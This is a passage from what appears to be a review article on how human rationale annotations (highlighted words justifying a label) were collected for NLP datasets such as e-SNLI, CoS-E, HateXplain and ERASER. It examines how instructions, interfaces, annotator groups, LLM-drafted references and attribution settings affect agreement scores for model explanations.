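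Camburu and colleagues also set standards of completeness that varied by label. For entailment, they required the explanation to justify every part of the hypothesis that wasn't in the premise. For neutral and contradiction, they encouraged workers to state everything relevant but accepted an explanation with one correct element. These standards applied to the written explanations, which workers had to build from their highlights. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the error rate was 19.6% for entailment, 7.3% for neutral and 9.4% for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues attribute the higher rate for entailment partly to workers who gave one argument when several were needed, since shorter answers took less effort.

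DeYoung and colleagues list e-SNLI among four datasets whose rationales are "(more or less)" exhaustive by default, but the collection rules don't support that for neutral and contradictory pairs. If a hypothesis contradicts its premise in two ways, a worker could mention only one.

### Questions and claims

*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the CoS-E dataset. Crowd workers saw a multiple-choice question with its correct answer and were asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" They had to highlight at least one relevant word in the question before they could continue, and they also wrote a short explanation. Only one worker explained each question, so we can't tell from the data whether a second person would have marked the same words.

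The workers highlighted words in the question only, whereas ERASER gives models both the question and the answer options. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, one option is "have fun". A model might connect "friends" with "fun", but only "friends" could be in the human rationale. The highlights are also coarser than the instruction suggests. Rajani and colleagues asked for words, but ERASER's training data for CoS-E has exactly one highlighted span per question, averaging 7.4 tokens. In e-SNLI, spans average 1.8 tokens, with about two per pair. A method that picks scattered keywords would therefore suit e-SNLI better than CoS-E, although both instructions asked for words.

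In MultiRC, each question depends on several sentences and can have several correct answers. DeYoung and colleagues made each pair of question and candidate answer a separate item labeled "true" or "false". The human rationale belongs to the question, so the same sentences are the reference for both right and wrong answers. If a model rejects a wrong answer because of some other sentence, that sentence counts as a false positive.

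FEVER began with 185,445 claims, which people wrote by altering sentences from about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. According to *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, annotators then labelled each claim and looked for evidence sentences. They didn't always find all the evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which reports on a competition that used the dataset, acknowledges a trade-off between annotation speed and the share of evidence found. Whenever a competing system retrieved evidence missing from the original data, the organisers had it annotated and added it to the test set.

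ERASER's version of FEVER probably has fewer gaps, because DeYoung and colleagues removed claims with support in more than one document. Members of their team also re-annotated some of the data, and the token F1 between the new and original rationales was a reassuring 0.87, though the check covered only 24 documents.

### Posts and court cases

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers classify each social media post in *HateXplain* as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. They then asked for highlights on the posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive. They tried to send each post back to the people who had classified it, but this wasn't always possible. The highlights were supposed to justify the final label, so someone who had called a post offensive might have to justify other people's decision to call it hateful.

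Workers marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and posts average 23 tokens. Mathew and colleagues averaged the two or three highlights for each post and converted the averages into weights that sum to 1. They gave every token in a normal post the same weight, since nobody had highlighted those posts. These weights suited their plan to train a model's attention on human rationales, but anyone who wants a yes-or-no label for each token has to choose a cut-off.

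The labels themselves are open to dispute. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a classifier that disagreed with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed the disagreements and judged 335 of them problematic, or 17% of the test posts. They found posts labeled "normal" that insulted people for their identity and posts labeled "hate speech" that had no clear target. They reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, so their findings don't give an error rate for the whole dataset. Where a label is wrong, any highlight supports the wrong conclusion, and a model that classifies the post correctly would reasonably mark different words.

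ECtHR, a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, is at the coarse end. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, define a rationale as a selection of whole paragraphs. According to Utrecht University's list, about 11,000 cases have lower-quality "silver" rationales and 50 have "gold" ones from a legal expert. Chalkidis and colleagues found that some of the usual constraints on extracted rationales, such as keeping them short and continuous, didn't help with paragraphs or needed reformulating. A paragraph is already continuous text, so a penalty that stops a model from scattering its choices across single words is less needed.

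### ERASER's exhaustive highlights

Recall is a clean measure only against an exhaustive reference, so DeYoung and colleagues collected new highlights for all or part of the test set in three of their seven datasets:

- **Film reviews:** Two fluent English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, annotated 200 reviews and took about five minutes on each.
- **Evidence Inference:** Four medical professionals annotated 125 reports of clinical trials, with one person per report and an average of 31 minutes.
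- **BoolQ:** Three crowd workers annotated each of 199 Wikipedia articles, with an average of 21 minutes.

Each yes-or-no question in BoolQ came with a Wikipedia passage, but the dataset didn't preserve the full article. DeYoung and colleagues searched an archived copy of Wikipedia for the closest match and used the matching passage as the original reference rationale. This passage shows where the question came from, but nobody had highlighted it as a justification for the answer.

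ERASER's validation data shows how the exhaustive highlights differ from the originals in two datasets, one of film reviews and one of questions about trials.

| | Share of text marked | Passages per item | Tokens per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 7.5% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews, exhaustive | 19.1% | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Evidence Inference, original | 1.4% | 1.3 | 40.3 |
| Evidence Inference, exhaustive | 4.5% | 5.0 | 35.2 |

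In Evidence Inference, the annotators marked nearly four times as many passages, of about the same length as before, as one would expect if they were looking for evidence that others had skipped. In the film reviews, the passages also became almost twice as long, so the annotators there seem to have changed the unit as well as the amount of evidence. A model that marks short phrases would lose recall against the new reference even if it found every passage. The exhaustive sets are smaller than the originals, with 50 film reviews instead of 150, so some of the difference may come from the choice of documents.

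The gap is large enough that a model trained on the original highlights could imitate them perfectly and still appear to miss most of the evidence. If the model marked 7.5% of each review, as the original annotator did, and every marked word were also in the exhaustive reference, its recall would be about 0.39 and its token F1 about 0.56. For Evidence Inference, the highest possible F1 would be about 0.47.

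Merging the annotations may have made the film reference less exhaustive again. To measure agreement, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote on every token. With two annotators, a majority presumably means both. That would explain why the average annotator had a recall of 0.99 against the vote but a precision of 0.69. Each person marked almost everything in the merged version, along with many words that the other person didn't. If the released test set follows the same vote, it leaves out about 30% of what each annotator marked as evidence. Keeping every word that either person marked would suit an exhaustive reference better, though it would also keep both people's mistakes.

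Comparing each annotator with the majority also raises the agreement figures, because the annotator's own marks help form that majority. Even so, kappa for BoolQ was only 0.62. Workers received $1.50 per article, but the task took 21 minutes, longer than DeYoung and colleagues had expected. The pay was therefore little more than $4 an hour, which gave workers a reason to stop before they had marked everything.

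### Missing instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, checked what researchers had reported about the annotation of ERASER's seven datasets. For the new exhaustive highlights in the film reviews, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, they found information about the workers and their pay but no detailed instructions. The other four datasets, CoS-E, e-SNLI, MultiRC and FEVER, came with instructions but no information about the workers' qualifications or pay. For FEVER, Chiang and Lee couldn't tell whether the annotators came from a crowdsourcing site.

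The missing instructions matter most for the exhaustive highlights. "Mark all the evidence" could mean every word that expresses an opinion, every sentence that contains one, or every fact that makes the conclusion more likely. The doubling of passage length in the film reviews might come from the wording of the request, the examples the annotators saw, or their own habits. Chiang and Lee's experiments show that wording alone can change how much people mark, but nobody can tell whether it did here without the original instructions.

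Few other datasets require exhaustive marking. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets with explanations, so the ten in the table are a small sample. Utrecht University's list has 29 entries, and it quotes or describes the instructions for 20 of the 25 that include highlights. Only Yelp-HAT's instructions explicitly require annotators to mark everything. Several others set a limit, such as two or three sentences, the *k* most important words, or the most important words and phrases "but not all". Under such a limit, the length of the human rationale partly reflects the researchers' choice.

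### References that a language model drafts

Some recent reference rationales start with a language model. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) and *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), both from January 2026, needed word-level rationales for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. Neither dataset had any. *Learning to Explain* trains a small network to predict human highlights from a model's attention, and *LIME-LLM* presents a new version of the attribution method LIME.

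Both describe the same procedure. The researchers first tested several language models on HateXplain and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose highlights they judged the most reliable when compared with human highlights. They then highlighted words in 30 examples from each new dataset by hand, tried seven prompts and kept the one that worked best. On SST-2, the chosen prompt had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, so Claude marked about a third more words than people did. On CoLA, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.92. Claude then annotated thousands of training sentences, and the researchers discarded those where it predicted the wrong label. Finally, two people checked some of Claude's highlights for the test sentences.

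| | Sentences checked | Krippendorff's alpha | Reported average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 195 | 0.84 | 3 words |
| CoLA | 51 | 0.64 | 15 words |

The main text of both papers describes the test rationales as the independent work of two human annotators, but according to the appendices, the annotators independently verified rationales that a language model, Claude, had generated. Two people who start with the same draft will agree wherever both leave it alone, so if neither changed anything, alpha would be 1 however odd the draft was. An alpha of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that people would highlight the same words without Claude's suggestions.

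Both papers compare these figures with an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain and attribute the lower value to the subjectivity of hate speech. But Mathew and colleagues report 0.46 while describing how workers voted on the labels, so it appears to measure agreement about the class of a post rather than about which words to highlight.

The average length for CoLA is also puzzling. Mihaila had each existing attribution method mark 15 tokens per sentence, to match the reported average. Several methods found every word in the reference, with a precision of about 0.21. Since they marked at most 15 words, and only 21% of those were in the reference, the reference can't average much more than three words. Mihaila calculated the 15 from the training sentences, which Claude had annotated, so those highlights may have been much longer than the ones in the test set. Marking 15 tokens was far too many for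 the test set, and the best existing method had a token F1 of 0.356, about the score for marking every word if the reference covers 21% of the text. Mihaila's own method, which didn't have to mark a fixed number of words, reached 0.468.

It is hard to say whose convention a reference like this follows. The researchers' 30 examples determined which prompt was used, crowd workers' highlights of hateful posts helped determine which model wrote the drafts, and Claude decided what to mark in each new sentence. The two checkers could overrule Claude, but they could more easily overlook a word it had failed to mark than one it had marked wrongly.

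An evaluation can also be circular if related models help produce both the explanations and the references. LIME-LLM uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rewrite sentences, and the references for SST-2 and CoLA began as drafts by an older Claude model. As a partial check, Mihaila and colleagues also ran their method with models from other companies. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a method ranks the reference words above the others. On SST-2, Claude scored 0.681, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 0.682 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 0.578. On CoLA, Claude scored 0.598, Gemini 0.544 and GPT-4.1 0.578. These results show no consistent advantage for Claude, but with 50 test sentences per dataset, they can't rule out a small one.

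## Experiments that changed the instructions or the interface

The "ALL" in Yelp-HAT's instructions should produce longer highlights than the film reviews' request for the most important words, but comparing the two datasets can't confirm this because their texts and annotators also differ. A proper test gives similar people the same texts with different instructions. Two teams published such experiments in 2022.

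### Six wordings for the same ten reviews

In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) recruited 332 people in the US and the UK through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Everyone read the same ten film reviews, totalling 2,254 words and ranging from a few lines of praise to long plot summaries. Participants labelled each review as positive or negative, then on the next screen marked the words and phrases that supported their choice, by clicking on single words or dragging across several. Sullivan and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions and analysed 18 people in each.

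The first phase compared six wordings:

- a neutral request for the most important words and phrases
- the same request, limited to words that would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews
- the neutral request with a target of 10% to 20% of the words
- the same target with a live counter on the screen
- Zaidan and colleagues' request for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film
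- Sen and colleagues' request for "ALL" words and phrases that suggest the label

The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the wording, and the differences were not statistically significant. The six groups also marked much the same words. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many of the 18 people had marked each word in the ten reviews, then correlated the counts between groups, and found correlations from 0.91 to 0.95. The highest was between the "ALL" wording and Zaidan and colleagues' wording, although one should produce exhaustive highlights and the other selective ones.

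Asking for all the evidence, even in capital letters, may therefore not be enough to make a rationale exhaustive. DeYoung and colleagues' exhaustive highlights covered far more of the film reviews than the original highlights did, so something besides the request probably contributed, such as training, examples or the choice of annotators.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, though. People within a group differed a lot, with standard deviations of 4.1 to 6.9 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 5.5 points, a comparison between two groups of 18 has about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference and will often miss a smaller one. The target of 10% to 20% was also a weak test, since people typically marked about 12% anyway. Wording did affect how often people marked some phrases. One reviewer avoids giving away the plot and writes "you'll be glad I didn't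 say too much". Eleven of the 18 people looking for words that would generalise to other reviews marked "you'll be glad", compared with three to five under three of the other wordings.

Differences between people were much larger than differences between wordings. Among people given Zaidan and colleagues' wording, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%. Participants nearly always agreed on the label, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 1 for six of the reviews and at least 0.8 for the others. They agreed much less on the rationales, with an average alpha of 0.28 to 0.35 even among people with the same instructions and software.

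This matters because many datasets have three annotators per text or fewer. Sullivan and colleagues repeatedly drew three people at random from each group and found that the correlation between wordings fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, gives the correlation to expect from groups six times as large if the only source of disagreement is the individuals who happen to be in them:

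$$r_{18} = \frac{6\,r_3}{1 + 5\,r_3}$$

For $r_3 = 0.60$ this gives 0.90, slightly below the correlations Sullivan and colleagues observed for the full groups. Personal differences are therefore enough to explain why the small groups disagreed, even if the wording had no effect.

### Removing the ability to drag

The last phase changed the software but kept Zaidan and colleagues' wording for all but one group. One group could drag across words as before. Another had to click on each word separately. A third also had to click on each word, and was asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group marked the phrase "worst movie I have seen" in one of the reviews.

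| | Dragging, "words and phrases" | No dragging, "words and phrases" | No dragging, "words" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of all words marked | 14.2% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Marked "worst" | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Also marked "movie" | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Marked the whole phrase | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Everyone marked "worst", but the software affected how much of the phrase they marked with it. If a model marked only "worst", its average token F1 over these five words would be roughly 0.6 against the people who could drag, 0.8 against those who had to click, and 0.9 against those who had to click and were looking for words.

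This phrase exaggerates the contrast. Everyone in the first two phases could drag, but in 11 of those 12 groups at most six people marked the phrase through to "seen". The medians are firmer evidence, because the 5.7% for people who couldn't drag is lower than the median for any of the six wordings, and the drop after removing dragging was statistically significant.

More annotators would not remove the difference between highlights made with and without dragging. The two kinds of highlights had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53 between groups of three annotators. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.87 for groups of 18, but the actual correlations were 0.76 to 0.84.

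People who had to click each word separately finished significantly faster. Sullivan and colleagues had expected the separate clicks to make people more careful, but the faster times fit the simpler explanation that people stopped sooner because each additional word required another click. If so, some of the difference between a highlighted phrase and a highlighted word reflects effort rather than a judgement about which words count as evidence.

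The software also changed the kind of evidence people marked. Adjectives made up 17% of the marked words when people could drag, and 37% when they had to click and were looking for words. Those who clicked while looking for words marked 22% of all the adjectives in the reviews, but no more than 7% of any other part of speech. The negative review containing "worst movie" ends with a joke that nobody would watch the film unless every other film on earth "had been destroyed". Most people who could not drag marked only "destroyed". A model would lose points for marking the rest of the joke, although "destroyed" makes little sense as a criticism on its own.

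The request for "words" was tested only without dragging, so its effect in an ordinary interface is unknown. Without dragging, agreement was higher for "words" (average alpha 0.38) than for "words and phrases" (0.29).

In another phase of the experiment, some participants marked evidence for their own label and then had to mark evidence for the opposite one. They typically marked 3.5% to 4.8% of the words as opposing evidence, and in two of the three groups more than 70% of people marked the same word for both sides at least once. Someone might mark "not very interesting" as a reason to call a review negative and then "interesting" as a reason to call it positive. If a reference highlights evidence for only one label, it can't show whether a word outside the highlights was irrelevant or supported the other label.

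### Seven instructions and five attribution methods

Chiang and Lee changed the instructions more drastically and measured how this affected the scores of model rationales. They selected 100 film-review sentences from SST-2 and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with labels they considered clear. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing site, received the correct answer and marked every word 1 or 0. Three workers annotated each text under each instruction.

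Chiang and Lee had trouble finding careful workers. They warned that they would reject any answer with no marked words, but about 17% of the CoS-E answers from workers with past approval rates above 80% had none. The figure fell to 1.7% for workers with approval rates above 95%, but some of them marked only the first word or picked words apparently at random. Chiang and Lee therefore ran a trial and chose the workers for the main experiment by hand. This selection makes the effects of the instructions easier to see, but the same instructions might work differently on a less select group.

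Four of the seven instructions were loose. Workers had to mark "words" or "parts" that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two others added four worked examples to the request for supporting parts. The highlights in these examples were short in one version and long and continuous in the other. The last instruction replaced importance with a removal test, in which workers marked a word if taking it out would make them less confident in the answer.

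The table gives the share of words that people marked on each dataset and, for SST-2, the share of those marked words that were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"). The last two columns give agreement scores on SST-2 for two attribution methods, plain Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Instruction | Marked, CoS-E | Marked, SST-2 | Stop words, SST-2 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
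|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 32% | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting | 43% | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support | 30% | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 36% | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Parts that support, short examples | 33% | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Parts that support, long examples | 38% | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
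| Removal test | 20% | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The loose wordings had no consistent effect on highlight length. Highlights were shorter with "critical" than with "support" when Chiang and Lee asked for words in SST-2, but longer in the other three comparisons. Asking for "parts" rather than "words" didn't reliably produce longer highlights either.

The removal test cut the marked share by about 40% on both datasets, compared with the average of the loose wordings. It also produced the best agreement between workers on SST-2. The long examples increased the marked share from 32% to 45% on SST-2 and from 30% to 38% on CoS-E, compared with the same wording without examples. Chiang and Lee meant the short examples to encourage minimal highlights, but people marked slightly more with them than with no examples. Neither set of examples improved agreement.

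To score an attribution method on a sentence, Chiang and Lee took the average length of the three human highlights, rounded down, and had the method mark that many words. They then calculated Cohen's kappa between the method's marked words and each human highlight, kept the highest value for each sentence, and averaged those values over the 100 sentences.

Gradient scored between 0.39 and 0.42 whatever the instruction, and Smooth Gradient, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, scored between 0.40 and 0.43. Integrated Gradients varied more, from 0.34 to 0.47. It scored higher than both other methods under the removal test and the request for supporting parts, and lower than both under the other five instructions. A researcher with only one set of annotations would have found only one of these rankings.

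Every method marked about as many words as people did under the same instruction, so a mismatch in length didn't cap the scores and can't explain this. Yet the scores for Integrated Gradients fall as human highlights get longer, with a correlation of −0.94 across the seven instructions. Longer highlights may be harder to match because they test more of a method's ranking. In a 20-word sentence, people would mark about four words with the removal test and about nine with the long examples, so a method that finds the best four words but orders the rest badly would do well only on the removal test. The longer highlights also contain a higher proportion of stop words, which a method may have no reason to rank highly.

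Chiang and Lee give no margins of error. If kappa varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 100 sentences would have a standard error of 0.03. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for the range of 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, but it could easily explain Gradient's range of 0.03.

Taking the best of three kappas raises all the scores, probably most where the annotators disagree, because a method can then match any of three quite different highlights. The annotators' highlights were most similar under the removal test, so its scores should have risen least. This makes the high score of Integrated Gradients under that instruction more convincing, but the 0.47 still measures agreement with the closest of three annotators rather than a typical one.

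The pattern did not hold on CoS-E. Integrated Gradients scored 0.30 under the removal test and between 0.29 and 0.36 overall, while Gradient and Smooth Gradient scored far higher under every instruction, at 0.55 to 0.61. Chiang and Lee suggest that their CoS-E model was too inaccurate for its explanations to mean much, since it chose the right answer only 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for their SST-2 model.

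They also suggest that the removal test favours Occlusion, a perturbation method that hides one word at a time, because the annotators followed nearly the same procedure in their heads. The evidence for this is weak. On SST-2, Occlusion scored 0.34 under both the removal test and the request for supporting parts. On CoS-E, its lowest score, 0.29, came under the removal test.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

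The claim that instructions greatly affect the form and completeness of rationales fits Chiang and Lee's results fairly well, but Sullivan and colleagues found large effects from the interface and only small ones from the instructions. Later summaries sometimes cite the two experiments together as evidence for the claim.

The findings of Chiang and Lee and of Sullivan and colleagues are easier to reconcile than they seem. In both experiments, synonyms for "important" had no clear effect on how much people marked. With Chiang and Lee's loose wordings, annotators marked 29% to 38% of the text on SST-2, so the highest share was about 1.3 times the lowest. For Sullivan and colleagues' six wordings, the ratio was about 1.5. Changes to the task had larger effects. The removal test gives annotators a question to answer about each word, and the long examples show them where a highlight might end.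 When annotators can't drag, a long highlight takes more work.

The interface may also help explain why people marked so much more in Chiang and Lee's experiment, although they couldn't drag there either. They had to enter a number for every word, so marking a word took no more effort than rejecting it. In Sullivan and colleagues' version without dragging, leaving a word unmarked took no effort. The texts differ too, since a single sentence from a film review usually contains less filler than a full review.

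Neither experiment tested every combination, so we don't know whether the removal test still shortens highlights when people can select text by dragging, or whether worked examples have the same effect on long documents.

### What annotators know before they mark

Annotators may have to choose a label before they mark anything, or they may receive the label with the text. *ER-Test* (2022) compared the two procedures while measuring how long annotation takes. The overlap between different people's rationales was 0.78 when they received the label and 0.66 when they had to choose it. Supplying the label makes reference rationales look more consistent, but this may be partly because it hides disagreement about the answer, since people who choose different labels will mark different words.

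Giving annotators the reason as well as the label seems to remove most of the remaining disagreement. In *LiTEx* (2025), two annotators read 201 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, each with its label and a written explanation, and highlighted the parts of the text that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an average intersection over union of 0.889. So when people highlight different words, they may often have different reasons in mind, not just different habits about where a highlight should end.

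The same two people's highlights had overlaps of only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original e-SNLI highlights. *LiTEx* attributes this to subjectivity, but e-SNLI's rule for neutral pairs, which allowed highlights only in the hypothesis, may also have contributed. If the new annotators highlighted words in the premise that the explanation referred to, their highlights would differ from the originals even where they understood the reason in the same way.

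Annotators can also start from a finished draft, as two people did when they checked Claude's highlights for SST-2. Mihaila attributes their high agreement to obvious sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The reviews in Sullivan and colleagues' study are full of such words too, yet alpha was about 0.3 for people who started from unmarked text. But full reviews leave more room for disagreement than SST-2's single sentences, so the comparison only suggests that starting from a draft raised agreement.

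### Differences between groups of annotators

Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, examined whether rationales also differ between groups of people. They collected highlights from six groups of Prolific workers, one older and one younger group each for Black, Latino and white annotators. The texts came from SST-2, CoS-E and DynaSent, which contains sentences from customer reviews. One person from each group annotated each text. Annotators chose their own labels because people often misjudge the reasons for other people's choices. After exclusions, 744 annotators remained. The researchers compared rationales only for the 522 texts to which all six groups had given the same label.

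White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to those of the other groups, and young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar on the two sentiment datasets. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also compared the highlights with rationales from 16 language models. They extracted these rationales with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output back through its layers to the input, and matched the average share of words marked to that in the group's highlights. On the sentiment datasets, the models' rationales matched older annotators' highlights more closely than younger annotators', as measured by token F1, in every ethnic group except white annotators on SST-2.

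The groups also marked different amounts of text:

| Share of words marked | Black, older / younger | Latino, older / younger | White, older / younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 33.7% / 32.5% | 31.5% / 29.8% | 34.7% / 29.1% |
| SST-2 | 32.1% / 25.1% | 30.7% / 27.8% | 29.1% / 32.7% |

In all six comparisons, the models agreed better with whichever age group had marked more words, including the one case where that was the younger group. Token F1 would produce this pattern even if the models were not biased toward any group, because marking words at random at the same rate as a group gives a score roughly equal to that rate. This effect alone would create a gap of about 0.06 between the highest and lowest groups on DynaSent and 0.08 on SST-2. The actual gap between a model's best and worst groups averaged 0.054. On CoS-E, where the share of words marked differed by only about two percentage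 points between groups, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found no large group differences.

The shares cover all the annotations, but the F1 scores cover only the texts with full agreement on the label, so the match doesn't prove that length caused the gap. A score that corrects for chance would be a better test. The models' average token F1 was 0.29, close to what random marking at these rates would produce, so it is hard to conclude that the models shared any group's reasons.

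Length is a less convincing explanation for some of the differences between the human groups. Young Black annotators marked 32.5% of the words in DynaSent, slightly more than average, yet agreed least with the others. But each annotator saw only about ten texts, and each group had 26 people on SST-2 and 48 on DynaSent. If annotators' habits varied as much as those in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment, a few unusual annotators could noticeably change a group's results.

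For CoS-E, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues borrowed Chiang and Lee's removal test because they wanted short, precise highlights. Their annotators marked 33% of the words, while Chiang and Lee's had marked 20%. The questions came from the same dataset, but the workers, the interface and the selection of questions differed, and this time the annotators chose their own answers. Even a precise instruction evidently does not keep rationales the same length when the rest of the procedure changes.

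### Recording where people look

Eye-tracking requires no instructions about marking text. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used gaze recordings of people who read short texts to find the answer to a question. Software estimated from an ordinary webcam which word each person was looking at, and the time spent on a word became its weight. Readers don't have to choose between marking words and phrases or decide when a highlight is complete.

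The recordings came from 126 readers of English, 51 of Spanish and 19 of German. For comparison, Brandl and colleagues used the answers that crowd workers had marked in the texts. These answers averaged between 1.6 and 2.9 tokens, depending on the language. Brandl and colleagues call them rationales, but an answer is not quite the same as the reason for it. If a text says that a museum opened in 1911, the answer to "When did it open?" is "1911", but a person explaining that answer might also mark "opened".

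The area under the ROC curve measures how well reading times picked out the answer. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every word in the answer received more attention than any word outside it. The average was around 0.6 for English and Spanish and 0.7 for German. Model explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 0.67 and 0.96.

Some of the weakness comes from the equipment. In a small test with a single laptop and controlled lighting, the webcam's accuracy averaged 54% for people without glasses and 20% for people with them. With 19 unpaid volunteers, whose recordings were more accurate, the median score for picking out the answer from gaze rose to between 0.77 and 0.81 on a subset of the English texts. Some of the weakness also comes from how people read. Answers near the end of a text were harder to pick out, perhaps because readers had to look at everything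 before them, while readers who found an early answer could stop. Gaze therefore depends partly on where the evidence is in the text, which need not be true of a highlight made after reading.

Brandl and colleagues also ranked five explanation methods by their agreement with gaze and again by their agreement with the marked answers, for four models in three languages. The two rankings correlated significantly in nine of the 12 cases, with values from 0.52 to 0.97. Attention weights from a model's first layer consistently tended to rank higher against gaze than against the answers. As with Chiang and Lee's instructions, the way researchers collect human data can favour a particular method. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam recordings can't yet replace good highlights but are useful where collecting highlights isn't feasible. Since the answers were only two or three words long, their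 results don't show how closely gaze would match the longer highlights that people make when they justify a label.

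## Studies that score model highlights against human highlights

The way researchers collect human highlights can favour one explanation method over another, and so can the way they produce model highlights. With an attribution method, they have to decide how many tokens to keep and what counts as one token. Language models that explain their own answers return words instead of scores, but the prompt influences how many words they return and whether they pick single words or whole passages.

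### Settings that fix length and unit

Studies that use attribution scores usually keep the *k* highest-scoring tokens, but there is no standard value for *k*. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that used 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 or 11. The value 11 was a quarter of the average sentence length in the data. The values 1 and 2 came from a controlled search for specific shortcut cues, where keeping so few tokens makes sense.

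A fixed *k* limits the agreement score even when *k* equals the average length of the human highlights. In e-SNLI, people highlighted four words per sentence pair on average, with a standard deviation of three. If a method always keeps four words, its token F1 can't exceed 0.40 against a person who marked one word, or 0.73 against a person who marked seven.

Another study on the list kept every token with a score above 0.1. Kamp and colleagues point out that scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. If the scores for a text add up to 1, the average score is 0.2 in a five-word sentence and 0.025 in a 40-word one, and at most nine words can pass the threshold at any length.

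Some researchers instead match the length of the human highlights, as Chiang and Lee did for each text. This removes the ceiling, but it gives the method information it wouldn't have in ordinary use, since a new text has no human highlight to copy the length from.

Systems that learn to select text don't need a *k*, but their penalties do the same job. In Lei and colleagues' system, each selected word costs $\lambda_1$ and each switch between selected and unselected words costs $\lambda_2$. Suppose the generator picks "worst", "movie" and "seen" from the middle of a sentence that contains "worst movie I have seen". That makes three words and four switches, for a penalty of $3\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$. Adding "I" and "have" brings the penalty to $5\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, which is lower whenever $\lambda_2$ is larger than $\lambda_1$. In general, filling a gap of $g$ words adds $g\lambda_1$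 and saves $2\lambda_2$, so the penalties favour filling any gap shorter than

$$\frac{2\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

words. If "I" and "have" make no difference to the predicted rating, this ratio alone determines whether the model returns keywords or a phrase.

MaRC, the method that *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* introduces, applies similar pressure to a classifier that someone has already trained. It gives each word a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the masked part of the text with meaningless padding. It then adjusts the values until the visible part strongly indicates the label and the hidden part doesn't. Two further terms shape the result:

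$$a\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i m_i\Big)^2 - b\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

The researcher chooses $a$ and $b$. The term with $a$ penalises the share of the text that MaRC selects, whereas Lei and colleagues' penalty counts words, so MaRC allows longer rationales in longer texts. The term with $b$ rewards large values of $\sigma_i$, which controls how far one word's weight spreads to its neighbours. A word $d$ places away receives a fraction $e^{-d^2/\sigma_i}$ of that weight. When $\sigma_i$ is 1, the next word receives 37% and the one after it 2%. When $\sigma_i$ is 10, they receive 90% and 67%, and MaRC tends to highlight passages.

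Spreading the weight across neighboring words is reasonable because "good" means something different after "not", so a rationale should include the context. But it also builds the human habit of marking phrases into the method. If such a method agrees with people better than one that scores each word separately, the smoothing may explain the difference, even if both methods found the same evidence.

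A smaller problem is that many language models split some words into pieces, such as "un" and "loading", and an attribution method may score each piece separately. Researchers then have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose "un" scores 0.2, "loading" 0.3 and "ships" 0.35. Adding the pieces puts "unloading" first with 0.5, while averaging them or taking the higher one puts "ships" first. Adding therefore favours words that the model splits. MaRC avoids the choice by using a single mask value for all the pieces of a word.

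*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that when attribution methods disagree, researchers first check that the methods explain the same output and use the same unit. The same check makes sense when one of the two rationales comes from a person.

### Choosing the number of words for each text

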